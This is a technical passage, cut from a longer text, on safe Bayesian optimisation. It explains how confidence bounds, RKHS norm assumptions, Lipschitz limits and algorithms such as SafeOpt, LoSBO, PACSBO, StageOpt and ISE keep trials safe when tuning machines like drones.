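Here x₁ to xₙ are the centres of the bumps and α₁ to αₙ are their weights. The square of the norm is

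‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the other members of the family are limits of such sums. If the prior mean is not zero, g stands here for the deviation from that mean.

The norm is large for functions that change sharply. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. A function that falls from +1 to −1 has a norm of at least 1.4 if it falls over a distance of 3, at least 4.1 over a distance of 0.5, and at least 20 over a distance of 0.1.

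A limit B on the norm also keeps g within B prior standard deviations of the prior mean and, with this kernel, keeps its slope from exceeding B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slope limit of this kind in place of a separate Lipschitz constant.

### From the norm to β

Given an upper bound B on the norm, the band holds for all settings and all trials with probability at least 1 − δ if

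β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R describes the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. λ is the noise variance the user gives the GP, so R/√λ is 1 if the user gets the noise level right. K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant.

B appears in the formula because, before any data arrive, a function with norm B may lie B standard deviations from the mean. The square root covers the noise. The determinant in it grows with the amount of information in the trials. In the example of the drone near a wall, where the prior standard deviation was 20 cm and the noise 10 cm, the determinant is 1 + 4n after n flights at the same gain, but 5ⁿ after n flights at gains far apart. Its logarithm reaches about 20 after 12 such separate flights. With B = 10, δ =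 0.01 and a noise ratio R/√λ of 1, this gives

β = 10 + √(20 + 9.2) ≈ 15.4.

Published applications of SafeOpt have set β to 2, 3 or 4. With δ = 0.01 and the same noise ratio, the square root in the formula is always above 3, so a β of 2 or 3 is too small to satisfy the formula even for a function with a norm of zero.

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Srinivas and colleagues published the first such bound in 2010 for noise of limited size, and the original SafeOpt used it. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced its constants in 2017 and allowed normally distributed noise, but their formula still contains the most information that any t trials could provide, which is hard to compute. The version above follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and needs only the settings actually tried.

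The formula in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* contains a misprint. Its noise term has the determinant where the square root of the determinant belongs, which doubles the logarithm and contradicts the identity printed just below it. The derivation by Tokmak and colleagues has the square root. In the calculation above, the misprint would raise β from 15.4 to 17.0, making the search more cautious than necessary but not unsafe.

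A valid β greatly slows the search. Suppose B is 2 in the drone example. After one flight at gain 2.0 with a measured clearance of 60 cm, β is 5.3 and the lower bound at 2.0 is about 7 cm, which is too low to certify even that gain. Five flights at 2.0 with an average clearance of 60 cm raise the bound to about 35 cm and certify gains within 0.27 of 2.0. With β = 2, a single flight certified gains within about 0.7. Gain 2.46 passed after that single flight, but with the valid β it can never pass from flights at 2.0 alone, because its lower bound stays below 6 cm however many flights there are.

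### How often the usual shortcut fails

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests how often a fixed β = 2 produces bands that miss part of the function. It generates 100 random functions of one parameter, each with a norm of exactly 10, draws 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each function, and fits a GP with the correct kernel to every set. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands per function failed to contain the whole function.

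That figure overstates the danger to a cautious search. According to the paper, the readings came from settings between 0 and 1, but the experimenters checked the band from −2 to 2. Far from the readings, the band is the same as the prior's, and a function with a norm of 10 can easily go outside it, whatever the readings are. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the functions.

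A second experiment ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, starting from a random safe setting, with the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. With β set to 2, there were 2,862 runs that included an unsafe trial. With β calculated from the true norm and δ = 0.01, no run did. With the same formula but B set to 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs included an unsafe trial.

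This function was the worst case among all 100 functions, each tested with 10,000 runs. Performance in the table is 0% if the recommended setting only just meets the threshold and 100% if it is the best setting anywhere.

| Choice of β in SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
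| From B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| From B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| From B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the permitted 1%, so a test based only on the average would have accepted this value of B. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and on the worst one the rate was 13 times the permitted rate. An operator can't know beforehand whether a machine resembles the average function or the worst.

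The correct bound produced no unsafe runs in a million, although the guarantee allows up to 10,000. It is therefore much more cautious than necessary on functions like these, and nearly a third of the runs never got started as a result.

A practitioner could find a β between these extremes by trial and error if the machine can withstand a few failures. This is unsafe when every failure means a crash, because the trials could cause the crashes that β is meant to prevent.

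### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The experimenters knew the norm because they had built the functions. For a real machine, nobody has found a reliable way to derive B from engineering knowledge. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the norm. Many use the function's exact values at a finite number of points, but they give only lower bounds, and the operator has only noisy values. Others use the function's frequency content and show that rapid oscillation raises the norm, but an engineer who knows that a motor responds smoothly still can't turn that knowledge into a value for B.

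Guessing a high B does not solve the problem either. In the table, using twice the correct B more than doubled the share of runs that never started. Tokmak and colleagues give an example in which a guess of five times the true norm left no setting certified.

The norm also depends on regions that a safe search will never visit. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant a at every step. If a is 0.99, an initial error of 1 cm practically vanishes within 1,000 steps. If a is 1.01, the error grows to about 210 metres. A performance measure based on that error falls steeply between the two values, so its norm is very large even if the measure is smooth among the safe settings.

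### When the kernel is wrong

A value of B is meaningful only for a given kernel. If the length scale in the earlier example is 0.5 instead of 1, a fall from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.5 needs a norm of only 2.3 instead of 4.1. Assuming a length scale that is too long is more dangerous than assuming one that is too short. With the squared-exponential kernel, the bell-shaped kernel in that example, a function built with a short length scale may not belong to the RKHS for a longer one, in which case no finite B is correct.

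Tokmak and colleagues call RKHS membership a mild assumption because, for many common kernels, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. However, closer approximations may need larger and larger norms, so this argument does not help with choosing B.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports tests with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel does. When the GP's length scale was four times too long, unsafe trials occurred in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly reduced performance. Using a squared-exponential kernel with the correct length scale for functions built from a Matérn kernel hardly changed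 performance. The length scale is therefore a greater concern for an operator than the type of kernel, at least for functions like these.

Users of Bayesian optimisation often re-estimate the length scale during a run. The guarantee does not cover this, because it assumes a kernel fixed in advance. If the first few readings come from a smooth part of g, the new length scale may be too long when the search approaches a steep part.

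### Safety from a slope limit alone

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes to stop using the GP to decide which settings are safe. The paper's algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), requires a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant L for g and a limit E on the size of the noise. A reading y at a setting x′ then implies g(x′) ≥ y − E. LoSBO puts y − E in place of the GP's lower bound in the Lipschitz rule, and adds a setting x to the safe set if

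y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

The seed settings are safe by assumption, and the slope limit ensures that g(x) ≥ h at every setting added later. The search tries only settings in the safe set, so every trial is safe. This guarantee is certain if L and E are correct, so it involves no δ. For example, with a reading of 1.5, a noise limit of 0.2, a slope limit of 1 and a threshold of 0, every setting within a distance of 1.3 is safe.

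The GP still helps choose which safe setting to try next. A poor kernel or a small β may make that choice inefficient but can't make it unsafe, so the user can adjust both during the run. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. Only 0.018% of its runs never got started. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm because its GP could be optimistic without compromising safety.

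These results depend on knowledge that an operator would not have. The experimenters computed each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%. The comparison was fair because SafeOpt used the same slope limit L, but it does not show what happens if L is wrong. LoSBO is also not proven to find the best reachable setting. According to the paper, it probably explores badly on some functions, although none appeared in the tests.

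Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so the drone's operator would have to choose a noise limit E that the noise rarely exceeds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and E = 30 cm, the chance of a reading being too high by more than E is about 0.13% per flight, or 6.5% over 50 flights. LoSBO never removes a setting from the safe set, so one such reading can leave dangerous gains certified for the rest of the run. Setting E = 40 cm reduces the risk over 50 flights to about 0.2%, but LoSBO then can't certify any neighbouring gain from a reading of 60 cm, because subtracting E leaves only the required 20 cm.

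Even when E is correct, noise can push the reading at a safe setting below the threshold and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop if the true value is just above it. The experimenters therefore set E to twice the actual noise limit, which ensures that readings at newly certified settings also stay above the threshold. In the example with a reading of 1.5, this reduces the safe distance from 1.3 to 1.1.

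### Is a slope limit any easier to know?

Several critics reply that LoSBO replaces one unknown number with another. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) objects that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is itself delicate. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concedes part of this. Estimating L from data would require evaluating g at several settings, and those evaluations would already have to be safe.

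The argument for assuming a bound on the slope is that people can reason about it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and says that practitioners must judge case by case whether the assumption is sound. A drone engineer can at least discuss whether clearance could change by more than 20 cm per unit of gain, and can check the answer in a simulator, but has no comparable way to discuss whether the RKHS norm is below 10.

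A slope limit has another advantage if g is continuous and the search can vary its settings continuously. Any straight path from a safe setting to an unsafe one must then cross the threshold, and the proof only needs L to limit the slope up to that crossing. A steep drop that begins below the threshold therefore doesn't require a larger L, although it would still increase the RKHS norm. This is another reason to set h well above the level at which damage begins, since the steepest part of g may then lie below h.

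This does not answer the critics completely. If performance collapses within a tiny range of settings, the drop may begin above the safety threshold. An L large enough to bound the drop would then allow only tiny steps, and a smaller L would be unsafe. LoSBO gives no safety guarantee to an operator who cannot justify any value of L.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep SafeOpt's bounds and estimate the norm during the search. However, no finite set of readings can put an upper limit on the norm, because g could have a narrow dip between any two readings, and the narrower the dip, the larger the norm. The norm of the GP's mean is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as the data accumulate, and an underestimate can make the bounds too narrow to guarantee safety. Every method of this type therefore has to assume something about how g behaves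 between readings.

Tokmak and colleagues published the first such method with a probabilistic guarantee, PACSBO, in 2024. A neural network first predicts the norm from the norm of the GP's mean and the density of the readings. The method then generates q random functions that fit the readings to within the noise, and computes their norms. It accepts a value of B only if

B ≥ (average norm of the random functions) + w, where w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

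The margin w comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of q independent draws can be from its long-run value. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

PACSBO assumes that the true norm is no larger than the long-run average norm of the random functions. Hoeffding's inequality ensures that the method estimates this average well, but not that the true norm is below it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially if the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the random functions have small weights. They left a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

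Tokmak and colleagues provided such a proof in 2025, with a different estimate. They sort the norms of 1,000 random functions, discard some of the largest and take the largest that remains. With their settings, the method can discard nearly 80. This step relies on the scenario approach, a method from control theory that uses random samples to find decisions that hold in most cases. It gives 99% confidence that the estimate exceeds the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01, the probability of a completely safe run is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The risk of an unsafe run could therefore be as high as 11%, far more than the 1% implied by δ alone, though an operator could reduce it by discarding fewer functions and accepting a larger B.

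The method also estimates separate norms in small cubes around the tried settings, so that a sharp drop in a distant unsafe region does not restrict the search everywhere. In a test on a function with a norm of 5, the method found the best setting without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with B = 25 failed to find that setting in the time allowed, and SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe trials.

The 2025 method assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this essentially makes the guarantee Bayesian. Safety again depends on a prior, here the procedure for generating the random functions, and is no longer guaranteed for every fixed function up to a given complexity.

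In the main check of the estimate, it was too low for only two of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10. But the test functions were also sums of randomly placed kernel bumps with random weights, rescaled to a chosen norm, so they closely resembled the functions used for the estimate. The check therefore gives little evidence of how the estimate would perform on a real machine with a sudden instability that no such sum is likely to reproduce.

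### Bounds from sampled functions

If safety already depends on a distribution of random functions, one can skip the norm and build the band directly from the samples. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The user writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions and specifies a probability distribution for the weights. The method draws many sets of weights and simulated noise, then adjusts each set of weights as little as possible so that the resulting function fits the readings after allowing for that noise. At each setting, the lowest and highest values among the sampled functions become the lower and upper bounds.

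If the true function is one more draw from the same distribution, it is unlikely to lie outside the band spanned by the m sampled functions. At any single setting, the chance that it lies below all m samples is at most 1 in m + 1. Covering every setting at once takes more samples. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard scenario formula required 21,338 samples to give 99.9% confidence that the band contains the true function with at least 90% probability. Only 41 of those samples touched the edge of the band anywhere.

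A refinement called wait-and-judge uses that observation. It draws a smaller collection, counts how many functions determine the band's edges, and draws a new collection if the count is too high for the collection's size. In the same example, it stopped with a collection of 674 functions after drawing 1,877 in total, and its band was also narrower over most of the range.

This approach can represent sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out. A user who expects a machine to switch abruptly between two modes can choose basis functions with steps. In one demonstration with such functions, the band contained a discontinuous test function both after one reading and after fifteen.

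The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in that it applies to each trial separately rather than to the whole run. At the 90% level used in the experiments, each trial may have up to a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the trials were independent and each carried that full risk, 88% of runs with 20 trials would include an unsafe one. The actual risk may be much lower, since a band can be wrong at settings that the search never tries, but an operator who needs a guarantee for the whole run would have to choose a much stricter level and draw many more functions.

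The method also assumes that, given the readings, the true function follows the same distribution as the adjusted samples. The adjustment is a convenient way to fit the data, but it generally does not give the distribution that Bayes' rule would, so the assumption can fail even if the user's original distribution was right.

Tokmak and colleagues note that the argument works for any distribution that can be sampled. An operator with a good simulator could randomly vary its masses, delays and friction, keep the versions that match the readings and use them to form the band. Safety would then depend on the real machine being a typical draw from that simulator. Tokmak and colleagues leave open how well the bounds hold when the sampling model is wrong.

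## Choosing the next experiment

With valid bounds, an operator knows which settings are safe to try but still has to choose among them. A trial can be useful by finding better performance or by raising a lower bound enough to certify new settings as safe.

GP-UCB, a standard bandit method, always tries the setting with the highest upper bound. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) tested Safe-UCB, a version restricted to the safe set, and found that it can get stuck. Settings at the edge of the safe set often perform only slightly better than the threshold, so their upper bounds soon fall below those of better settings elsewhere. Safe-UCB then stops trying them and never certifies the settings beyond them as safe. SafeOpt, introduced in the same paper, avoids this by keeping a separate list of settings that could enlarge the safe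 set.

### SafeOpt step by step

The original SafeOpt uses one function f for both performance and safety and works on a finite grid of settings. The user supplies a GP prior, a Lipschitz constant L, a safety threshold h and an initial set S₀ of settings known to be safe.

Each round starts by updating the bounds. The GP gives a band Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± βσₜ₋₁(x), and SafeOpt keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier bands:

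Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x).

The lower and upper ends of this interval are lₜ(x) and uₜ(x), and its width is wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − lₜ(x). Before the first trial, the interval runs from h to infinity at the seed settings and is unbounded everywhere else. The overlap rule means the bounds never loosen, so a setting that enters the safe set stays in it.

SafeOpt then computes the safe set from the lower bounds and the slope limit:

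Sₜ = {x′ : lₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁}.

Next it marks the potential maximisers, which are the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best:

Mₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ the highest lₜ in Sₜ}.

A setting drops out of Mₜ when even its upper bound is below another setting's lower bound.

The potential expanders are the safe settings that might certify something new:

Gₜ = {x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside Sₜ}.

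This is the test for the safe set with the upper bound in place of the lower bound. It selects settings that would certify a new neighbour as safe if their true values equalled their upper bounds.

Finally, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting on either list:

xₜ = the x in Mₜ ∪ Gₜ with the largest wₜ(x).

The rule is pessimistic about which settings are safe and optimistic about which safe settings are worth trying.

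### Two rounds on a small grid

Suppose the settings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the threshold is 0, the slope limit is 1 per unit, and the seed is 2. Readings at the seed give the bounds [1.4, 1.8]. The lower bound of 1.4 certifies every setting within 1.4 of the seed, so the safe set is 1, 2 and 3.

| Setting | Bounds | Width | Potential maximiser | Potential expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 2.3] | 1.8 | Yes | Yes, could certify 0 |
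| 2 | [1.4, 1.8] | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 3 | [0.4, 2.8] | 2.4 | Yes | Yes, could certify 4 and 5 |

All three settings are potential maximisers, because their upper bounds exceed 1.4, the highest lower bound. Setting 2 is not an expander, because its value is at most 1.8 and the nearest uncertified settings are 2 away. SafeOpt tries setting 3, which has the widest confidence interval.

Suppose the new bounds at 3 are [2.0, 2.4]. The lower bound certifies 4 as safe with a margin of 1.0, and 5 with a margin of zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use the slope limit to get the bounds at 4 and 5 below, although SafeOpt would take them from the GP.

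| Setting | Bounds | Width | Potential maximiser | Potential expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 2.3] | 1.8 | Yes | Yes, could certify 0 |
| 2 | [1.4, 1.8] | 0.4 | No | No |
| 3 | [2.0, 2.4] | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | [1.0, 3.4] | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | [0.0, 4.4] | 4.4 | Yes | No |

Setting 2 can no longer be the maximum, because its value is at most 1.8 and setting 3's is at least 2.0. Only setting 0 remains uncertified, and only setting 1 is close enough to certify it. The next trial is at setting 5, whose lower bound equals the threshold.

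SafeOpt often makes choices like this one because uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tried, while the safety margin shrinks. The most uncertain certified setting is therefore often also the most dangerous. If f(3) is 2.0 and f actually falls by 1.1 per unit, the trial at 5 has a value of −0.2 and is unsafe. A small error in L or in the bounds therefore matters more than it would if SafeOpt chose its trials at random from the safe set.

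### What the theorem guarantees

At any time, SafeOpt's recommendation x̂ is the safe setting with the highest lower bound. Sui and colleagues proved that if L, the norm bound and β are valid, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every trial is safe, and from some trial t* onwards

f(x̂) ≥ f*_ε − ε,

where f*_ε is the value of the reachable optimum when the search can learn f only to within ε. In the notation used here, where β is the number of standard deviations, t* is the first t for which

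t/(β²γₜ) ≥ C·(|R| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).

|R| is the number of settings that a search with perfect measurements could reach from the seed, and σₙ is the noise standard deviation in a problem scaled so that the prior standard deviation is 1. The information gain γₜ is the most that any t readings could reveal about f, which for a GP is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²).

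The proof uses the fact that, while the safe set stays the same, both lists can only shrink and the widths on them fall. Once every expander's width is below ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or SafeOpt has already certified everything reachable at that accuracy. The safe set can grow at most |R| times, which gives the factor |R| + 1.

The theorem depends on information gain because each reading has to reduce the uncertainty about other settings too. With a smooth kernel, a few readings reveal most of the function, so the growth of γₜ soon slows and t overtakes it. With a rough kernel, γₜ keeps growing for longer and t* is larger. A valid β also increases with γₜ, which makes the difference in t* larger still.

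The bound is far too loose for planning an experiment. For five reachable settings with σₙ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives more than 3,500 trials even when β is only 2. Yet 25 readings at each setting, or 125 in all, would narrow every band to 0.4.

The theorem does not guarantee finding the global optimum, which may lie in a safe region that the search cannot reach from its seed. A coarse grid can also put a setting out of reach. If f(1) is 0.9 in the example, no reading at 1 can certify setting 0 as safe, because the slope limit allows f to fall by 1 between them. On a grid with half the spacing, readings at 1 would certify setting 0.5, and if f(0.5) were 0.8, readings there would certify setting 0. A finer grid extends the search, but it also increases |R| and the amount of computation.

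### Tests of SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on problems that matched its assumptions. They drew 100 random functions of two parameters from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, placed each on a 50 × 50 grid, and ran 100 trials from each of 100 random safe seeds. They estimated L from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same GP.

On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB. In some runs, Safe-UCB stopped at a local optimum because it neglected poor settings near the boundary. Both were very unlikely to try a setting below the threshold. Unrestricted GP-UCB found better values than the reachable optimum, but some of its trials were unsafe. The test confirms that an algorithm needs separate candidates for expanding the safe set. It doesn't show how SafeOpt behaves with a wrong kernel, because SafeOpt used the same kernel that generated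 the test functions.

The film test used real ratings from MovieLens-100k, which covers 943 users and 1,682 films. The experimenters described each film by 20 numbers learned from a training group's ratings. They modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of those numbers, which amounts to a GP with a linear kernel. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated.

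For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, and all four scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Over 300 recommendations per user, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe ones, and SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable films.

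SafeOpt's advantage over Safe-UCB was small here. Ratings take only five values, so every algorithm soon found a top-rated film, and the test could not distinguish them by final performance. The safety result also did not hold in the later film test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Finding expanders without a Lipschitz constant

The 2015 paper also proposed certifying a setting when its lower bound from the GP is above the threshold, even if the Lipschitz rule does not certify it. The theorem still holds for this combined rule, with the size of the whole grid in place of |R| + 1. If L is infinite, only the GP rule remains.

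Berkenkamp and colleagues used this version on the drone. It needs another way to find expanders, since the original test contains L. For each safe setting x, the algorithm pretends that a trial there has returned its upper bound u(x), refits the GP with this imaginary reading, and checks whether any new setting would pass:

G = {x in S : the refitted lower bound at x′ is at least h for some x′ outside S}.

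In the earlier example of a drone near a wall, after one flight at gain 2.0, the upper bound at gain 2.46 was 75 cm and the lower bound at gain 3.18 was 6 cm, below the required 20 cm. If a noise-free reading at 2.46 were 75 cm, the lower bound at 3.18 would rise to about 47 cm, above the required 20 cm, so gain 2.46 is an expander.

The test is slow because the algorithm must refit the GP for each candidate and then check the settings outside the safe set. A grid with 100 values for each of three parameters has a million settings. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid search with numerical optimisation. One search finds the potential maximiser with the widest confidence interval. Another finds a pair of settings, one safe and one not yet certified, such that an optimistic reading at the first would certify the second.

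The two approaches were compared by tuning three controller gains for a ball-screw drive, a mechanism that turns rotation into linear motion. The tuning aimed to minimise a combined measure of position error and speed overshoot.

| Method | Computing time | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 10 grid points | 4 s | 10.2 |
| SafeOpt, 1,000 grid points | 14 s | 7.0 |
| SafeOpt, 2,500 grid points | 56 s | 4.3 |
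| Numerical optimisation | 17 s | 3.4 |

The last row shows the best of several solver configurations the researchers tried, so the comparison favours their method. They left the solver's effect on safety and convergence to later work. Missing the widest candidate only slows the search, but the solver must enforce the safety constraint exactly.

### Expanding first and optimising second

When separate functions measure performance and safety, SafeOpt computes the safe set and the expanders from the constraints, and the potential maximisers from the objective. It then tries the candidate with the widest confidence interval for the objective or any constraint.

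SafeOpt compares widths that are measured in different units. Suppose the width for clearance is 30 cm at one setting and 10 cm at another, while the widths for a performance score are 0.2 and 0.9. SafeOpt picks the first setting because 30 is the largest number. If the operator records clearance in metres, its widths become 0.3 and 0.1, and SafeOpt picks the second setting because 0.9 is now the largest. The operator can divide each width by the function's prior standard deviation, but that still assumes that one standard deviation of clearance matters as much as one of performance.

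StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced, avoids most of this comparison by splitting the search in two. The first stage tries only expanders and always picks the one with the widest bounds on a constraint:

xₜ = the x in Gₜ with the largest wₜⁱ(x) for any constraint i.

When expansion ends, the second stage runs an ordinary method inside the safe set. In the paper this is GP-UCB:

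xₜ = the x in Sₜ with the largest μ_f(x) + βσ_f(x).

On the small grid, both algorithms begin with setting 3. In the second round, SafeOpt tries 5, whereas StageOpt tries 1, the only remaining expander. StageOpt tries 5 only after it has finished with 1.

Separate stages also let the operator measure something different in each. In the first stage of a medical trial, the operator could ask patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable. In the second, the operator could ask which of two stimuli worked better, which is useful if patients find it hard to give a score.

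The method guarantees with high probability that all trials are safe and that the first stage certifies everything reachable at accuracy ε. The first stage does so within a number of trials given by nearly the same formula as SafeOpt's. The second stage then comes within a chosen tolerance ζ of the best value in the certified set. The number of trials it needs depends on the information gain for the objective and not on the number of settings.

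In the synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues ran StageOpt and SafeOpt on a 25 × 25 grid with either one or three constraints. They used 30 random combinations of functions, 10 safe seeds for each, and 100 trials per run. StageOpt switched stages when the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. Its safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's. StageOpt also reached good settings sooner, which Sui and colleagues attribute to its use of GP-UCB. GP-UCB concentrates on settings that look good, while SafeOpt picks the most uncertain potential maximiser even if it is unlikely to be the best.

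The constraints in these tests varied only a tenth as much as the objective. Unless the SafeOpt implementation rescaled the widths, the objective would have dominated its choices, which would have favoured StageOpt in the comparison. In a simpler test with one constraint, the two performed about equally well. Constrained expected improvement, limited to a 0.1% chance of violation per trial to match the others' guarantee, failed to find the best setting.

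StageOpt wastes trials when the best setting is close to the seed. If a drone performs best at gain 2.2 and every gain from 0 to 10 is safe, StageOpt still maps the whole range before concentrating on 2.2. The switching rule used in the tests can add as many as 10 trials in which the safe set does not grow. SafeOpt can identify a nearby optimum earlier, but it also selects expanders without considering performance, so it keeps widening the safe set in directions where f is clearly poor.

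A more selective approach expands the safe set only towards settings that look promising. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Chan, Paulson and Mesbah (2023) first find the most promising setting anywhere, safe or not. They then find the closest point to it on the boundary of the safe set, and try the most uncertain safe setting near that point. GoOSE, a method for Markov decision processes, also expands the safe set towards chosen goals.

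### Choosing trials by their information

The width at a setting measures uncertainty about that setting, but expansion depends on how much a trial there would reveal about the safety of other settings. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule called ISE that maximises this information directly.

For any setting z, the GP gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy

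H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measures the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and zero when the answer is certain. The information that a trial at x would give about z is the expected fall in this entropy:

I(x; z) = H(z) − E[H(z) after a reading at x].

ISE searches over all pairs of a safe setting x and any setting z, finds the pair with the largest I(x; z), and tries x.

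The expectation has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation, ln 2·exp(−c·r²). Here r = (μ(z) − h)/σ(z) is the number of standard deviations between the prediction at z and the threshold, and c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46. The result simplifies to

I(x; z) ≈ ln 2·[exp(−c·r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − aq))·exp(−c·r²/(1 − aq))],

where a = 1 − 2c ≈ 0.08 and

q = ρ²σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + σₙ²).

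The number q is the share of the variance at z that a reading at x would remove, and ρ is the current correlation between the constraint's values at x and z.

In the drone example, a gain of 3.18 has about an 11% chance of being unsafe under the model, so the entropy of whether it is safe is 0.35 nats. A second flight at gain 2.0 would remove 3% of the variance at 3.18 and provide 0.005 nats of information about its safety. A flight at 2.46 would remove 35% of the variance and provide 0.07 nats, about 14 times as much information.

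The formula also accounts for noise that varies between settings. If measurements at 2.46 had a standard deviation of 30 cm instead of 10 cm, the information from a flight there would fall from 0.07 to about 0.015. SafeOpt would still choose the same setting, because the extra noise doesn't affect the width at 2.46 before the flight.

Since I(x; z) is smooth, a numerical optimiser can search over all x and z without a grid. The formula also doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. However, the optimiser has to search twice as many dimensions as there are parameters, and it may stop at a local maximum.

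Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with versions of StageOpt's first stage that used different values of the Lipschitz constant L, on 100 random functions of two parameters. All the algorithms used the GP with β = 2 to certify settings, so L affected only the choice of expanders. ISE enlarged the safe set at least as fast as every version of StageOpt. But the expander test with an imaginary reading, which also does not use L, did about as well as ISE. Most of the improvement in this experiment may therefore come from dropping L rather than from measuring information.

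A second test showed how a badly chosen L wastes trials. The constraint was g(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05 with a threshold of 0, so every setting was safe but the margin shrank towards 0.05 as x increased. When L was too low, StageOpt classed nearly every safe setting as an expander and spent trials at negative x, where the margin was already large. When L was too high, StageOpt ran out of expanders as the margin shrank. For example, with L = 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, a setting needs an upper bound of at least 0.1 to be an expander, so an accurately measured setting at x = 4, where g(x) is about 0.07, does not qualify.

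ISE on its own only expands the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds an objective by combining ISE with max-value entropy search, an existing method that measures how much a trial would reveal about the best achievable value f*. That information is

α_f(x) = E[θφ(θ)/(2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ)], where θ = (f* − μ_f(x))/σ_f(x),

and the average is over plausible values of f*. The functions φ and Φ are the same as in expected improvement. The combined algorithm, ISE-BO, tries the safe setting at which the larger of the two kinds of information is greatest. It can therefore switch between expansion and optimisation at every trial. Both quantities are in units of information, which makes them easier to compare than widths in centimetres and scores, but the paper warns that the comparison works best when the objective and the constraint have the same scale.

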